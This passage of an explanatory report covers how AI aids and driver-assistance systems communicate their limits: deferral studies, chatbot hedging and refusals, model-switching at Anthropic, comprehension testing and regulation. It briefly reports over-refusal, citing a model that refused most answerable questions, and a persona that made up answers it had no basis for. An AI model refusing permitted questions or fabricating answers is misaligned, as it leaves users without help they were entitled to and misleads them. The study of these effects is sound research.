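Suppose the thresholds are 0.3 and 0.8. A picture with a score of 0.95 counts as an animal, one with a score of 0.1 counts as empty, and one with a score of 0.5 goes to a person. To choose the real thresholds, the researchers tested many pairs on pictures with known answers, looking for the pair that made the person and the model most accurate together within a limit on how many pictures people would have to review. Their system sent about 1% of pictures to a person. They estimated that this would cut the human work from about 302 hours a month to at most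 three.

Calculations like this depend on how well people do with the deferred cases:

team accuracy = share kept × aid's accuracy on those + share deferred × person's accuracy on those

In an invented example, a diagnostic aid decides 80% of cases, gets 95% of those right, and defers the rest, which are the difficult ones, to doctors. Doctors working alone are right in 85% of all cases. If they are right in only 60% of the deferred cases, the team is right in 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 60 = 88% of cases. A designer who uses the 85% figure for the deferred cases will expect 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 85 = 93%.

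The calculation also assumes that people judge a deferred case just as they would if the aid did not exist.

### What people do with a deferred case

Bondi and colleagues tested that assumption with 198 people recruited online, who each judged 80 pictures that the system had deferred. The researchers chose the pictures so that the model was right about exactly half. Participants saw 20 pictures with no message, 20 with a message that the model had deferred, 20 with the model's prediction, and 20 with both. The accuracies in the last two rows are calculated from averages the researchers report.

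| Message | Correct judgements |
|---|---|
| None | 58.4% |
| Model deferred | 61.9% |
| Model's prediction | about 56% |
| Both | about 59% |

People did best when they were told that the model had deferred but not what it had predicted. The researchers believe people took the message as a sign of a difficult picture and concentrated harder, but the experiment did not measure how long they looked. Participants also saw all four kinds of message in mixed order, so only some pictures were marked "deferred". In the working system, every picture that reaches a person has been deferred, so people might soon stop noticing the message.

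Showing the prediction did harm because it swayed people more when it was wrong. Compared with no message, a correct prediction raised accuracy by 5.1 percentage points and a wrong one lowered it by 8.7. Most people already agreed with the model when it was right, so there was little to gain. The pictures it got wrong were usually hard for people too, and participants were generally more likely to follow the prediction when they were less sure of their own judgement.

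If those two effects stayed the same, showing the prediction would break even when the model was right in a share p of the deferred cases:

5.1 × p = 8.7 × (1 − p), so p = 0.63

In a large set of test pictures, the model was right about only 58% of those it deferred. Showing its predictions for these pictures was worse than showing none, though a designer might expect some information to be better than nothing.

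The researchers do not expect the same pattern in every task. Two experts on the wildlife data also did better when they knew the system had deferred, but the other effects differed slightly.

### When one answer is missing

A diagnostic aid often answers several questions about the same patient and may decline only one of them. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this with 259 clinicians from nine US states, who read real hospital cases of acute respiratory failure. This condition can come from pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, or a combination of them. The clinicians had to decide on a treatment for each.

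Everyone judged three cases alone and then six with an aid that scored the likelihood of each disease. One group saw every score. For the other group, the aid withheld scores that were likely to be wrong and displayed "the model **defers** to you" instead. The researchers used the known diagnoses to choose which scores to withhold. They included some correct scores, 11% of those withheld, because no real error detector would be perfect. The results below cover only the diseases for which the aid would have deferred.

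| | No aid | All scores shown | Bad scores withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Wrong scores clearly made treatment decisions worse. Withholding them brought unneeded treatments back to the level without an aid, but clinicians still missed 42% of needed treatments, compared with 31% when they worked alone. The researchers note that missing a treatment may harm these patients more than giving an unneeded one.

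The most likely explanation is that clinicians read "defers" as "probably not". If the aid scores pneumonia at 90 and gives no prediction for heart failure, a clinician could easily assume that it found no heart failure. Jabbour and colleagues had tried to prevent this. Before seeing the aid, every clinician in the deferral group had to select the statement that the aid "may or may not believe the patient has the condition" and that they should make their own assessment. All of them did, but as a group they still undertreated. The drivers on the test track who hit the obstacle despite having heard about the car's limits made a similar mistake.

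Jabbour and colleagues suggest another possibility, that the diseases with scores came to mind more easily and crowded out the others. Either way, the problem arises because the aid answers only in part. In the wildlife study the aid gave one answer or none, and knowing that it had deferred made people more accurate. When the screen shows several answers, users read meaning into a blank next to them. A car that loses only some of its functions can mislead drivers in much the same way.

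The experiment has some weaknesses. The cases without an aid always came first, so tiredness could have contributed to the later errors. The researchers compared each group only with unaided performance, so the five-point gap between showing and withholding the bad scores is less certain than it looks. The clinicians were also answering a survey rather than seeing patients.

Experience with such aids may help. When the aid deferred, missed treatments rose from 35% to 37% among clinicians who had used a decision aid in their practice, and from 30% to 43% among those who had not. The study was too small to test this difference, and those who had used an aid were also older and more often physicians.

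A designer could try two alternatives that the study didn't test. One is to replace the blank with an instruction that can't be misread in the same way, such as "Heart failure not assessed: check for it yourself". The other is to withhold all three scores whenever one is doubtful, which would avoid the contrast but lose two useful answers.

### Chatbots that sound unsure

Because chatbots generate text, they can express uncertainty in the answer itself. *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports an early large experiment on how people respond to this. The 404 participants answered eight yes-or-no medical questions using any sources they liked. Most also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right half the time.

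One group saw these answers with doubt expressed in the first person in half of them, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". A second group saw impersonal doubt in half of them, such as "There is uncertainty, but it seems". A third group saw the answers without any doubt, and a fourth had no AI.

When the system expressed doubt in the first person, people became less confident in it and less likely to agree with it, and they gave more correct answers. They still accepted some wrong answers, but fewer. Doubt expressed impersonally had similar but weaker effects, which were not statistically significant.

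The improvement is surprising at first, because the researchers attached the doubt to answers at random. It therefore gave no hint of which answers were wrong. It probably helped by prompting people to check for themselves, and checking pays when the system is this unreliable. Roughly:

change in accuracy = extra share of people who check × (accuracy when they check − system's accuracy)

Suppose that when a system expresses doubt, an extra 20% of people check its answers, and that those who check are right 70% of the time. If the system is right half the time, accuracy rises by 0.2 × (70 − 50) = 4 points. If it is right 90% of the time, accuracy falls by 4 points. Expressions of doubt from an accurate chatbot therefore help users only if they come mainly when the chatbot is wrong.

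More recent work is less encouraging about signalling doubt in general. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reviews evidence that hedging reduced people's confidence in answers and how often they accepted them, without improving accuracy. It also describes an experiment by Zhang and colleagues (not the group that collected takeover times). Numerical confidence scores led people to accept confident recommendations more often than unconfident ones, but their decisions were no better, because the cases that were difficult for the AI were also difficult for them. Bondi and colleagues met the same obstacle. A signal of doubt helps only if the user has some way of finding a better answer.

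Small changes in wording can have a large effect on whether people rely on an answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often they did so after different opening phrases.

| Opening phrase | People who relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
| "I'm sure it's" | 88% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

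All these figures are multiples of four, which suggests about 25 responses per phrase, so gaps of a few points mean little. But "pretty sure" produced less reliance than "I would answer". A developer who adds "pretty sure" to reassure people could make them rely on the aid less.

*Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) cites a study by Xu and colleagues in which people trusted a model more when it expressed a medium level of uncertainty. Users may see a system that sometimes admits doubt as more honest, and may then believe it more than they should.

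Users can also miss a chatbot's expression of doubt in a long answer. In a crowdsourced experiment reported in *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), people rated the accuracy of false statements from 1 to 5, read a language model's response, and rated the statements again. Most forms of disagreement in the responses did not reliably show people that a statement was false. The researchers focused on the models' tendencies to correct people indirectly and to mix corrections with agreement. Participants had to list search terms they would take from each response, which hid the purpose of the study and probably drew some of their attention away from whether the statements were true. People looking up a fact in a hurry also have less attention to give to that question.

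This experiment was about correcting a user's false belief, not announcing a limit. But chatbots often announce their limits in the same way, with a polite clause in the middle of a paragraph. A fixed label above the answer would be harder to miss.

Sources are another way to let users judge an answer. According to the studies reviewed in *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), access to sources may help people spot wrong answers, but citations can also raise trust when they give little support to the claim. The review also cautions that records of real conversations contain what users typed next, but usually not what they believed or decided.

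### Chatbots that decline to answer

A chatbot can also decline to answer. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) shows that this has a clear drawback for developers. The study's 599 participants in the United States each saw 18 questions on subjects such as health, law and finance, with answers written in advance by two language models. Equal numbers of answers were correct and wrong. Depending on the group, the system refused none, two or four of the questions. Some refusals came with a reason, either that the system could not find enough relevant information or that the information conflicted.

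Participants rated their satisfaction with each response from 1 to 5. In every group that received refusals, they were most satisfied with correct answers, then with wrong answers, and least with refusals. They rated the wrong answers as less accurate than the correct ones, so they had not simply mistaken them for correct answers.

Giving a reason helped only when refusals were rare. With two refusals, it raised satisfaction with the refusals from 1.23 to 1.91. With four, the rise from 1.24 to 1.41 was not significant. Even 1.91 is close to the bottom of the scale. The reasons also gave little information. A user who reads "I found conflicting information" learns neither what the conflict was nor where to look next, and a more useful explanation might have helped more. The researchers cite earlier work by Wester and colleagues in which people responded better to refusals that gave more information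 or redirected them.

Nahar and colleagues found that participants rated a chatbot's answers as equally accurate whether it refused other questions often, rarely or never. They found no sign that refusals make a chatbot seem more careful and so increase trust in its other answers, as a developer might hope. Frequent refusals did not make those answers seem less accurate either.

Participants in this experiment faced no consequences from a wrong answer about a medicine, and they may have scored refusals poorly just because a refusal gave them nothing to rate. The experiment also didn't measure whether anyone acted on an answer. But satisfaction ratings still matter, because developers can use people's preferences to train and compare models. If they do so without correcting for the low ratings given to refusals, they will reward a model for guessing.

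In one experiment, an AI persona made up answers to 52% of the questions it had no basis for answering, and users accepted the made-up answer in more than half of those cases. Bang and colleagues found that a version of Llama 3.1 had the lowest rate of made-up answers in one test but refused nearly 57% of the questions it could have answered. Because such a model so often refuses questions it could answer, users learn very little from a refusal, just as drivers learn little from a warning chime that is usually false.

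### When a weaker model answers instead

When a request falls outside their limits, some chatbots now pass it to a less capable model instead of refusing or expressing doubt. Anthropic, a US developer of language models, released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Its announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, described separate programs called classifiers that screen requests. A less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers requests that concern cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or that appear to be part of an attempt to train a competing model on Fable's answers. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from deeplearning.ai, adds that Fable can be set to refuse such requests instead of passing them on.

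This is an unusual degraded mode. Fable may well be able to answer the question, but Anthropic restricts it because the knowledge involved could also help someone attack a computer system or make a weapon. The user receives a complete and fluent answer either way, so she would be unlikely to notice the change without a message.

Fable routes certain requests to an older, less powerful model, and Anthropic promises that users "will be informed whenever this occurs". *Behold Mythos!* likewise describes a message telling users that the less powerful model is responding. TechSpot, a technology news site, wrote that Fable switches models "silently", which contradicts both, though the writer may only have meant that the switch is automatic.

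Users learn from the message that a limit applies and which model is answering. They also need to know how much worse the answer might be, which varies a great deal. Opus may explain photosynthesis to a schoolchild as well as Fable would, yet do much worse on a long problem in protein design. Anthropic's description of Fable could help users judge the difference, since Anthropic says there that Fable's lead over its other models grows as tasks become longer and more complex. The announcement doesn't make clear whether a user's next question, on another subject, goes back to Fable. Users may abandon a conversation needlessly if they wrongly assume that Opus will keep answering, or trust later answers too much if they wrongly assume that they are back with Fable.

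How often people see the message depends on their work. In Anthropic's early data, more than 95% of sessions involved no switch. But at launch the rule covered most requests in biology and chemistry, so a biologist would have seen the message often. Anthropic deliberately made the classifiers cautious and expected them to catch harmless requests, as one of its staff also told Fortune (2026). A biologist who gets the message on routine questions has little reason to read it when the question is difficult.

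Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Anthropic later adjusted its safety interventions when it released Fable 5.1 in September.

The June announcement gives figures for how often the switch occurs and how well the classifiers resist attempts to get around them. It reports no test of whether users notice the message, understand it or treat the answer differently, and no known outside study has examined those questions. The closest evidence is mixed. Nahar and colleagues' results suggest that people will prefer an answer from Opus to a refusal, but Jabbour and colleagues' study of clinicians suggests that people can correctly state what such a message means and still not act on it.

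A clearer message might read: "Opus 4.8 answered this because it concerns biology. On long or complex problems, check its work more carefully than Fable's." This tells the user when the switch matters and what to do about it. A developer could compare it with the existing message by planting the same error in the answer shown with each and counting how many people find it.

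## Testing whether users grasp the limit

Asking people whether a message is clear is easy, but their answers give a developer little evidence of whether they understood it. Suppose a driver reads "Driver assistance reduced", concludes that her cruise control will brake a bit more gently than usual, and drives on. She would call the message clear because nothing in it puzzled her. Developers most need to find users like her, who misread the message without knowing it, but these users are likely to rate it highly.

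Designers can use people's opinions to screen symbols before testing them. In *Exploring the Use of Pictograms in Privacy Agreements*, participants saw each pictogram beside its meaning and estimated what percentage of the population would understand it. A pictogram passed if the estimate was above 87%, failed if it was below 47%, and otherwise needed a proper test, in which people have to work out the meaning themselves.

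Developers can't use trust ratings as a substitute for watching what people do when they reach a limit. A driver who knows that the car is still steering but no longer braking may give it the same trust rating, say 5 out of 7, as one who thinks it is doing both fairly well.

### Choosing the participants

Participants should resemble the people who will use the aid, including older drivers and people who have never opened the manual. The designer's colleagues are unsuitable because they know what the message is supposed to mean. In 1982 the US standards agency now called NIST tested workplace safety symbols on industrial workers and people from outside industry. Comparing such groups shows how much a symbol depends on knowledge that newcomers lack.

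Some participants should also have used the aid for a long time without a fault, because many drivers will have had months of uneventful driving before they get a limit signal on the road. Trust took about 185 km to level off in Beggiato's road study, so a participant who has had a 20-minute practice drive is probably more watchful than a real user. Owners of the car are the best recruits. If the aid is not yet on sale, the developer can bring the same people back for several fault-free sessions. The test should still include newcomers, because they may make different mistakes.

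Participants should also sit as they would in their own cars. *Human Factors Guidelines Report 3* (Souman, van Weperen and colleagues, 2021) cites a survey of 98 drivers, 39% of whom said they had used adaptive cruise control (ACC) to stretch their legs. Someone who keeps a foot over the brake because a researcher is watching will respond faster than they would in their own car.

### Presenting the signal and measuring the response

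Only the first signal fully surprises a driver. In the studies that Zhang and colleagues collected, drivers resumed control a second faster the second time. Each participant should therefore face the most important event first, without knowing that the drive includes one. The researcher can truthfully say that the study is about everyday use of driving aids, and explain the rest afterwards. An ethics committee has to approve this, and the test should take place in a simulator or on a closed track.

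To test the rain message, the developer could have people drive for 40 minutes on a simulated motorway. The rain starts well before the signal, so that it doesn't give the moment away. Then the radar fails, the ACC and collision warning stop, and the message appears. Ten seconds later the car ahead slows down. Half the participants see "Driver assistance reduced", and half see the rewritten message that begins "Control speed and distance yourself". The developer measures four things:

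1. **Noticing.** An eye tracker records whether and when the driver looks at the message. People can look without taking anything in, so the first question afterwards is "Did anything about the car change in the last minute?"
2. **Comprehension.** The driver says in her own words what has happened. The researcher then names each function in turn, including some that the fault did not affect, and she answers "working", "not working" or "don't know".
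3. **Action.** A driver who presses the button to restart the ACC within a second has responded quickly but wrongly, so the researcher records what she did as well as how soon.
4. **Timing.** The clock runs from the signal to the first deliberate action. The researcher also records the shortest time to collision in the seconds that follow.

The questions and the driving interfere with each other. If the simulator stops for questions right after the signal, the driver never gets to act. If it runs until she has braked, she may have learned about the limit from the closing gap rather than from the message. The developer can stop the drive a few seconds after the signal for half of each group and let the others continue.

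Average response times leave out drivers who never respond, which makes a message look more effective than it is. Studies should therefore report the number of drivers who never responded alongside the average.

### Scoring the answers

The developer should write the scoring key before the test, because seeing the answers first could make the key too lenient. *Symbol Comprehension Testing Protocol* (1991), written for American safety symbols, shows how strict a key can be. Participants see a picture of a hand near gears, with examples of a poor answer and a good one. "Gears and hand" and "be careful" are too vague. A good answer explains that moving gears are dangerous and that people should keep their hands away from the machine.

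| Driver's answer to the rain message | Score |
|---|---|
| "It won't slow down for traffic, so I have to" | Correct |
| "Something about the cruise control, so I'd be careful" | Too vague |
| "The steering has stopped as well" | Wrong, but fairly safe |
| "It will still beep if I get too close" | Dangerous |
| "It still keeps its distance, just less smoothly" | Dangerous |

Testers should count dangerous misreadings separately from other errors. A message that 90% of people understand may be acceptable if the other 10% are too cautious, but not if they expect the car to brake when it won't. NIST warned in 1980 that a badly designed symbol can be dangerous because people may read it as the opposite of what the designer intended. Two scorers who don't know which message each participant saw should mark the answers independently.

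### Trials with a missing or false signal

If a test always pairs a limit with a signal, researchers can learn how people comply with the signal, but not whether they notice a limit when the aid gives no signal or how they respond to a signal that is wrong.

| | A limit applies | No limit applies |
|---|---|---|
| **Signal** | Driver takes over speed and distance | Driver takes over, checks, and restarts the aid if it works |
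| **No signal** | Driver sees the gap closing and brakes | Driver keeps supervising and lets the aid work |

The silent trial matters most for limits that the aid can't detect. It can also show whether drivers who have had several accurate warnings start to wait for the next one, as they seem to have done in He and colleagues' experiment. To test this, the developer can give the same silent failure to these drivers and to drivers who have had no warnings.

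False signals can slow users' responses to later true ones. To measure this, a test should follow the false trial with a true one and include a comparison group that gets only the true signal.

Only the first event surprises people, so the developer has to assign them at random to groups whose first event is a true signal, a silent limit, or a false signal. Faults should also be rare within each drive, because someone who meets one every few minutes will start looking for them.

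### What 60 participants can show

Suppose 60 people see the new message and none of them makes a dangerous misreading. If p is the true share of users who would make one, then:

chance of finding none in 60 people = (1 − p)⁶⁰

If 4.9% of drivers misread the limit, a test with 60 participants would still have about a 5% chance of finding no misreadings. A developer who finds none can be 95% confident that the true share is no higher than about 5%, but can't rule out 4%, which would be 4,000 people in a fleet of 100,000 drivers. When a test finds no misreadings, dividing 3 by the number of participants gives the approximate upper bound.

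| Dangerous misreadings | Share in the test | True share could be as high as |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 20 | 0% | 14% |
| 0 of 60 | 0% | 4.9% |
| 1 of 60 | 1.7% | 7.7% |
| 3 of 60 | 5% | 12% |
| 0 of 299 | 0% | 1% |

Splitting 60 people into three groups leaves 20 in each, and finding no misreadings among 20 people is weak evidence that misreadings are rare. Giving each person five trials doesn't produce 300 independent results, because someone who misreads the message once will probably misread it again.

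Small tests can also miss problems. If 2% of users would misread the message dangerously, a test of 60 people has a 30% chance of including none of those users. Comparing two messages takes more people. The developer would need about 200 for each message to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in misreadings from 20% to 10%.

I think 60 drivers is still a sensible number to start with. If a fifth of drivers misread a message, the developer will almost certainly discover the problem in a test of that size and can fix it before paying for a larger one.

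### Pass marks for safety symbols

Safety symbols have had formal comprehension tests for decades. Under the international standard ISO 9186-1, *Graphical symbols* (2014), each respondent sees one version of a symbol with a note or picture of where it would appear. The tester asks "What do you think this symbol means?" and, if the symbol calls for action, what the respondent should do. The result is the percentage of correct answers. The standard leaves the pass mark to the body that decides whether to adopt the symbol.

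The American standard is stricter. ANSI's *Criteria for Safety Symbols* (ANSI Z535.3, 2011) refers to a required recognition score of 85%. It discourages multiple-choice tests because they limit the answers people can give, and In Compliance's *ANSI Z535.3* reports that the 2022 revision removed them. The 1991 protocol describes a draft of the standard that also allowed at most 5% "critical confusions" (roughly the dangerous misreadings described here), though that limit may have changed since.

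Few symbols do well against these marks. In *Safety sign comprehension of fiberboard industry employees*, 13 of 22 signs reached 67%, the mark the study takes from another ISO standard, ISO 3864. Only five scored above 85%. For a sign meaning "overhead obstacle", 35% of workers chose the right meaning and 39% chose "falling object hazard". They chose from a list, so the study doesn't show how many would have understood the sign without one. *A comparative investigation of machine learning algorithms for predicting safety signs comprehension* found that only one sign, "No smoking", met both marks.

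A limit signal could pass a test at 85% and still be unsafe. If 51 of 60 people tested understand it, the score is 85%, but the true share of users who understand it could be as low as 75%. At least 56 of the 60 would have to answer correctly to give 95% confidence that 85% or more of users understand it. Similarly, three critical confusions among 60 people would meet the 5% limit in the 1991 draft, but the true rate could be as high as 12%.

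These pass marks were meant for symbols that people can often stop and look at again. They do not cover speed or whether a driver notices the symbol. The open-ended questions and the separate limit on critical confusions are worth copying, but that limit needs to be much lower when the user has only a few seconds to act.

### Driving assessors as users

Scoring a takeover also requires a standard for what counts as a good one. In *How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?*, Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues took eight professional Dutch driving assessors into real traffic jams in November 2024. The assessors used the system themselves, rather than judging other drivers, and thought aloud. The researchers reasoned that the assessors' own habits would show what an examiner should expect of a candidate.

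Each assessor sat in the back of a modified Renault Espace with a dummy steering wheel and a live view of the road on a screen, while a hidden professional drove. A tablet turned orange for a non-urgent takeover request and red for an urgent one, with a sound in both cases. The assessors responded by pressing two buttons. The eight drives included 54 non-urgent and 34 urgent requests, and the assessors took over another 43 times without a request.

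When they received a request, the assessors described checking the mirrors and the space around the car and looking for the reason. They were confused when they could see none. One wondered whether he had missed something, perhaps a motorcyclist. Another asked himself what he was doing wrong. The experimenters could issue requests at random, so some may have had no cause. To the assessors, these were in effect false signals, and even experts devoted attention to trying to explain them.

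Bazilinskyy and colleagues propose that examiners assess whether drivers immediately check all round the car, look for the cause, are willing to take over unprompted when the system disrupts traffic, and confirm that the mode has changed. A test of a limit signal could record all four. The last is easy to overlook, as when one assessor pressed the buttons while the screen was still changing and thought the system had not reacted.

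The assessors mostly kept watching the road, although a Level 3 system allowed them to look away. One attributed this to his profession, and another thought ordinary drivers would check their mirrors less. Thinking aloud may also have kept them alert. They knew the automation was simulated and could not steer or brake, and the four experimenters did not all trigger requests in the same way. The study is useful for identifying what to look for, but it can't show how quickly or how well ordinary drivers take over.

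### What the rules require

UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping at Level 3, came into force on 22 January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to the United Nations (2020) treaty record. It calls a takeover request a "transition demand". If the driver doesn't respond, the car must bring itself to a stop, but it has to wait at least ten seconds before starting to, except after a severe failure. The EU's version of the text, reproduced by the legal database Lexploria, also requires the car to suspend films and other distractions on its own screens as soon as the demand begins. The regulation doesn't include a test of whether ordinary drivers understand the demand, though the automatic stop protects those who don't.

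UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) covers Level 2 aids and goes into limits in more detail. The original text came into force on 22 September 2024. When the car detects that it has passed a boundary, it must notify the driver immediately. When it detects one ahead, it must inform the driver "with appropriate lead time", which the regulation doesn't specify in seconds. If a failure disables some features, the car must show either which remain or which have gone, in an easily understandable way.

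If the car can't detect a boundary, the manufacturer must explain to the approval authority why that doesn't make the system unsafe. It must also give drivers free, plain information about the limits and must not mislead them about what the system can do.

The regulation requires the manufacturer to submit evidence that its monitoring of inattentive drivers and its warnings to them are effective. For drivers' understanding of the limits, the manufacturer has to submit only the "measures taken to encourage" that understanding. According to the regulation's introduction, neither the regulation nor the authority can guarantee that drivers read and understand the material. The authority does check some displays and some situations at the system's boundaries. A car must succeed in at least 90% of the relevant tests to count as having a declared capability, but no such threshold applies to drivers'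 comprehension.

These rules are changing, so a manufacturer has to check which series of amendments applies to its vehicle. ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026) reports that in January delegates endorsed standards that allow cars to start manoeuvres themselves, with hands off the wheel on motorways. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists proposals from April and May to amend the original text, including its paragraphs on system boundaries and on encouraging drivers to review information.

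The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets rules for AI systems it classes as high-risk, including many used in medicine and hiring. Article 13 requires instructions that state the system's capabilities, its limitations and the foreseeable circumstances in which it may cause harm. Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that the people overseeing it can understand its limitations, stay aware that they may rely on it too much, and override or stop it. Neither article applies directly to cars, which the Act leaves to vehicle-approval law.

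As adopted, the Act applied these duties from 2 August 2026 to the high-risk uses it lists, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to no later than December 2027 and August 2028 respectively. Providers therefore need to check the amended text for their date.

| Rule | What it requires | Proof that users understand? |
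|---|---|---|
| Regulation 157 | A transition demand, and a stop if nobody responds | No |
| Regulation 171 | Notice of detected boundaries and failures, and information about limits | No, only an account of the measures taken |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Instructions that state the limitations | No |
| AI Act, Article 14 | A design that enables people to understand limitations and intervene | No set test, but the design must make it possible |

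Article 14 comes closest to requiring proof that users understand the limit, because it concerns what people can do and not just what they receive. A provider could reasonably use a test like the one above as evidence. But a manufacturer could meet the UN rules with a message that one driver in 20 dangerously misreads.

### Records to keep after release

A test of a few hundred people can't cover every road, season and kind of user, so the developer has to keep counting how often users misunderstand the limit once the aid is on sale.

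| Record | How to count it | What a change may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts per hour | Per hour of use, by weather and software version | More false alerts, or just a foggy month |
| Time from alert to action | Median, slowest tenth, and number with no response | Drivers no longer notice or believe the alert |
| Overrides | Times the driver brakes or steers against the aid | The aid handles something badly, or drivers distrust it |
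| Deactivations | By the driver or by the aid, and whether the driver restarts it | Annoyance, distrust, or a limit that comes up too often |
| Incidents without an alert | Crashes and near misses while the aid was on and silent | Limits the aid doesn't detect |

The last record is the hardest to keep, because an aid does not log a limit it missed. The developer can search for hard braking and sudden steering with no alert beforehand, then replay the sensor data to see what the aid missed. A record with no such incidents needs the same caution as a test with no failures. If 3,000 hours of driving produce no incident, the true rate could still be one per 1,000 hours, which would mean 100 incidents a day across 100,000 cars that each use the aid for an hour a day.

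Regulation 171 requires the manufacturer to report, at least once a year, the distance driven with the system, the serious crashes it knows of, and how often the system switched itself off because of a failure or a boundary. A crash counts as serious only if it injures someone badly enough to need medical help or sets off an airbag or similar protection. The required list doesn't include how long drivers take to act after an alert, how often they switch the system off themselves, or near misses.

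The developer can split the records by software version to compare drivers' responses before and after a change to an alert, such as Tesla's switch from red to yellow. The comparison is fairest if some cars get the new version at random while the rest keep the old one for a few weeks.

None of these records shows what a driver believed. The developer could send a random sample of drivers one question after they have parked: "What had stopped working?" The answers will show that some drivers who braked promptly were reacting to the lorry ahead and never noticed the message.
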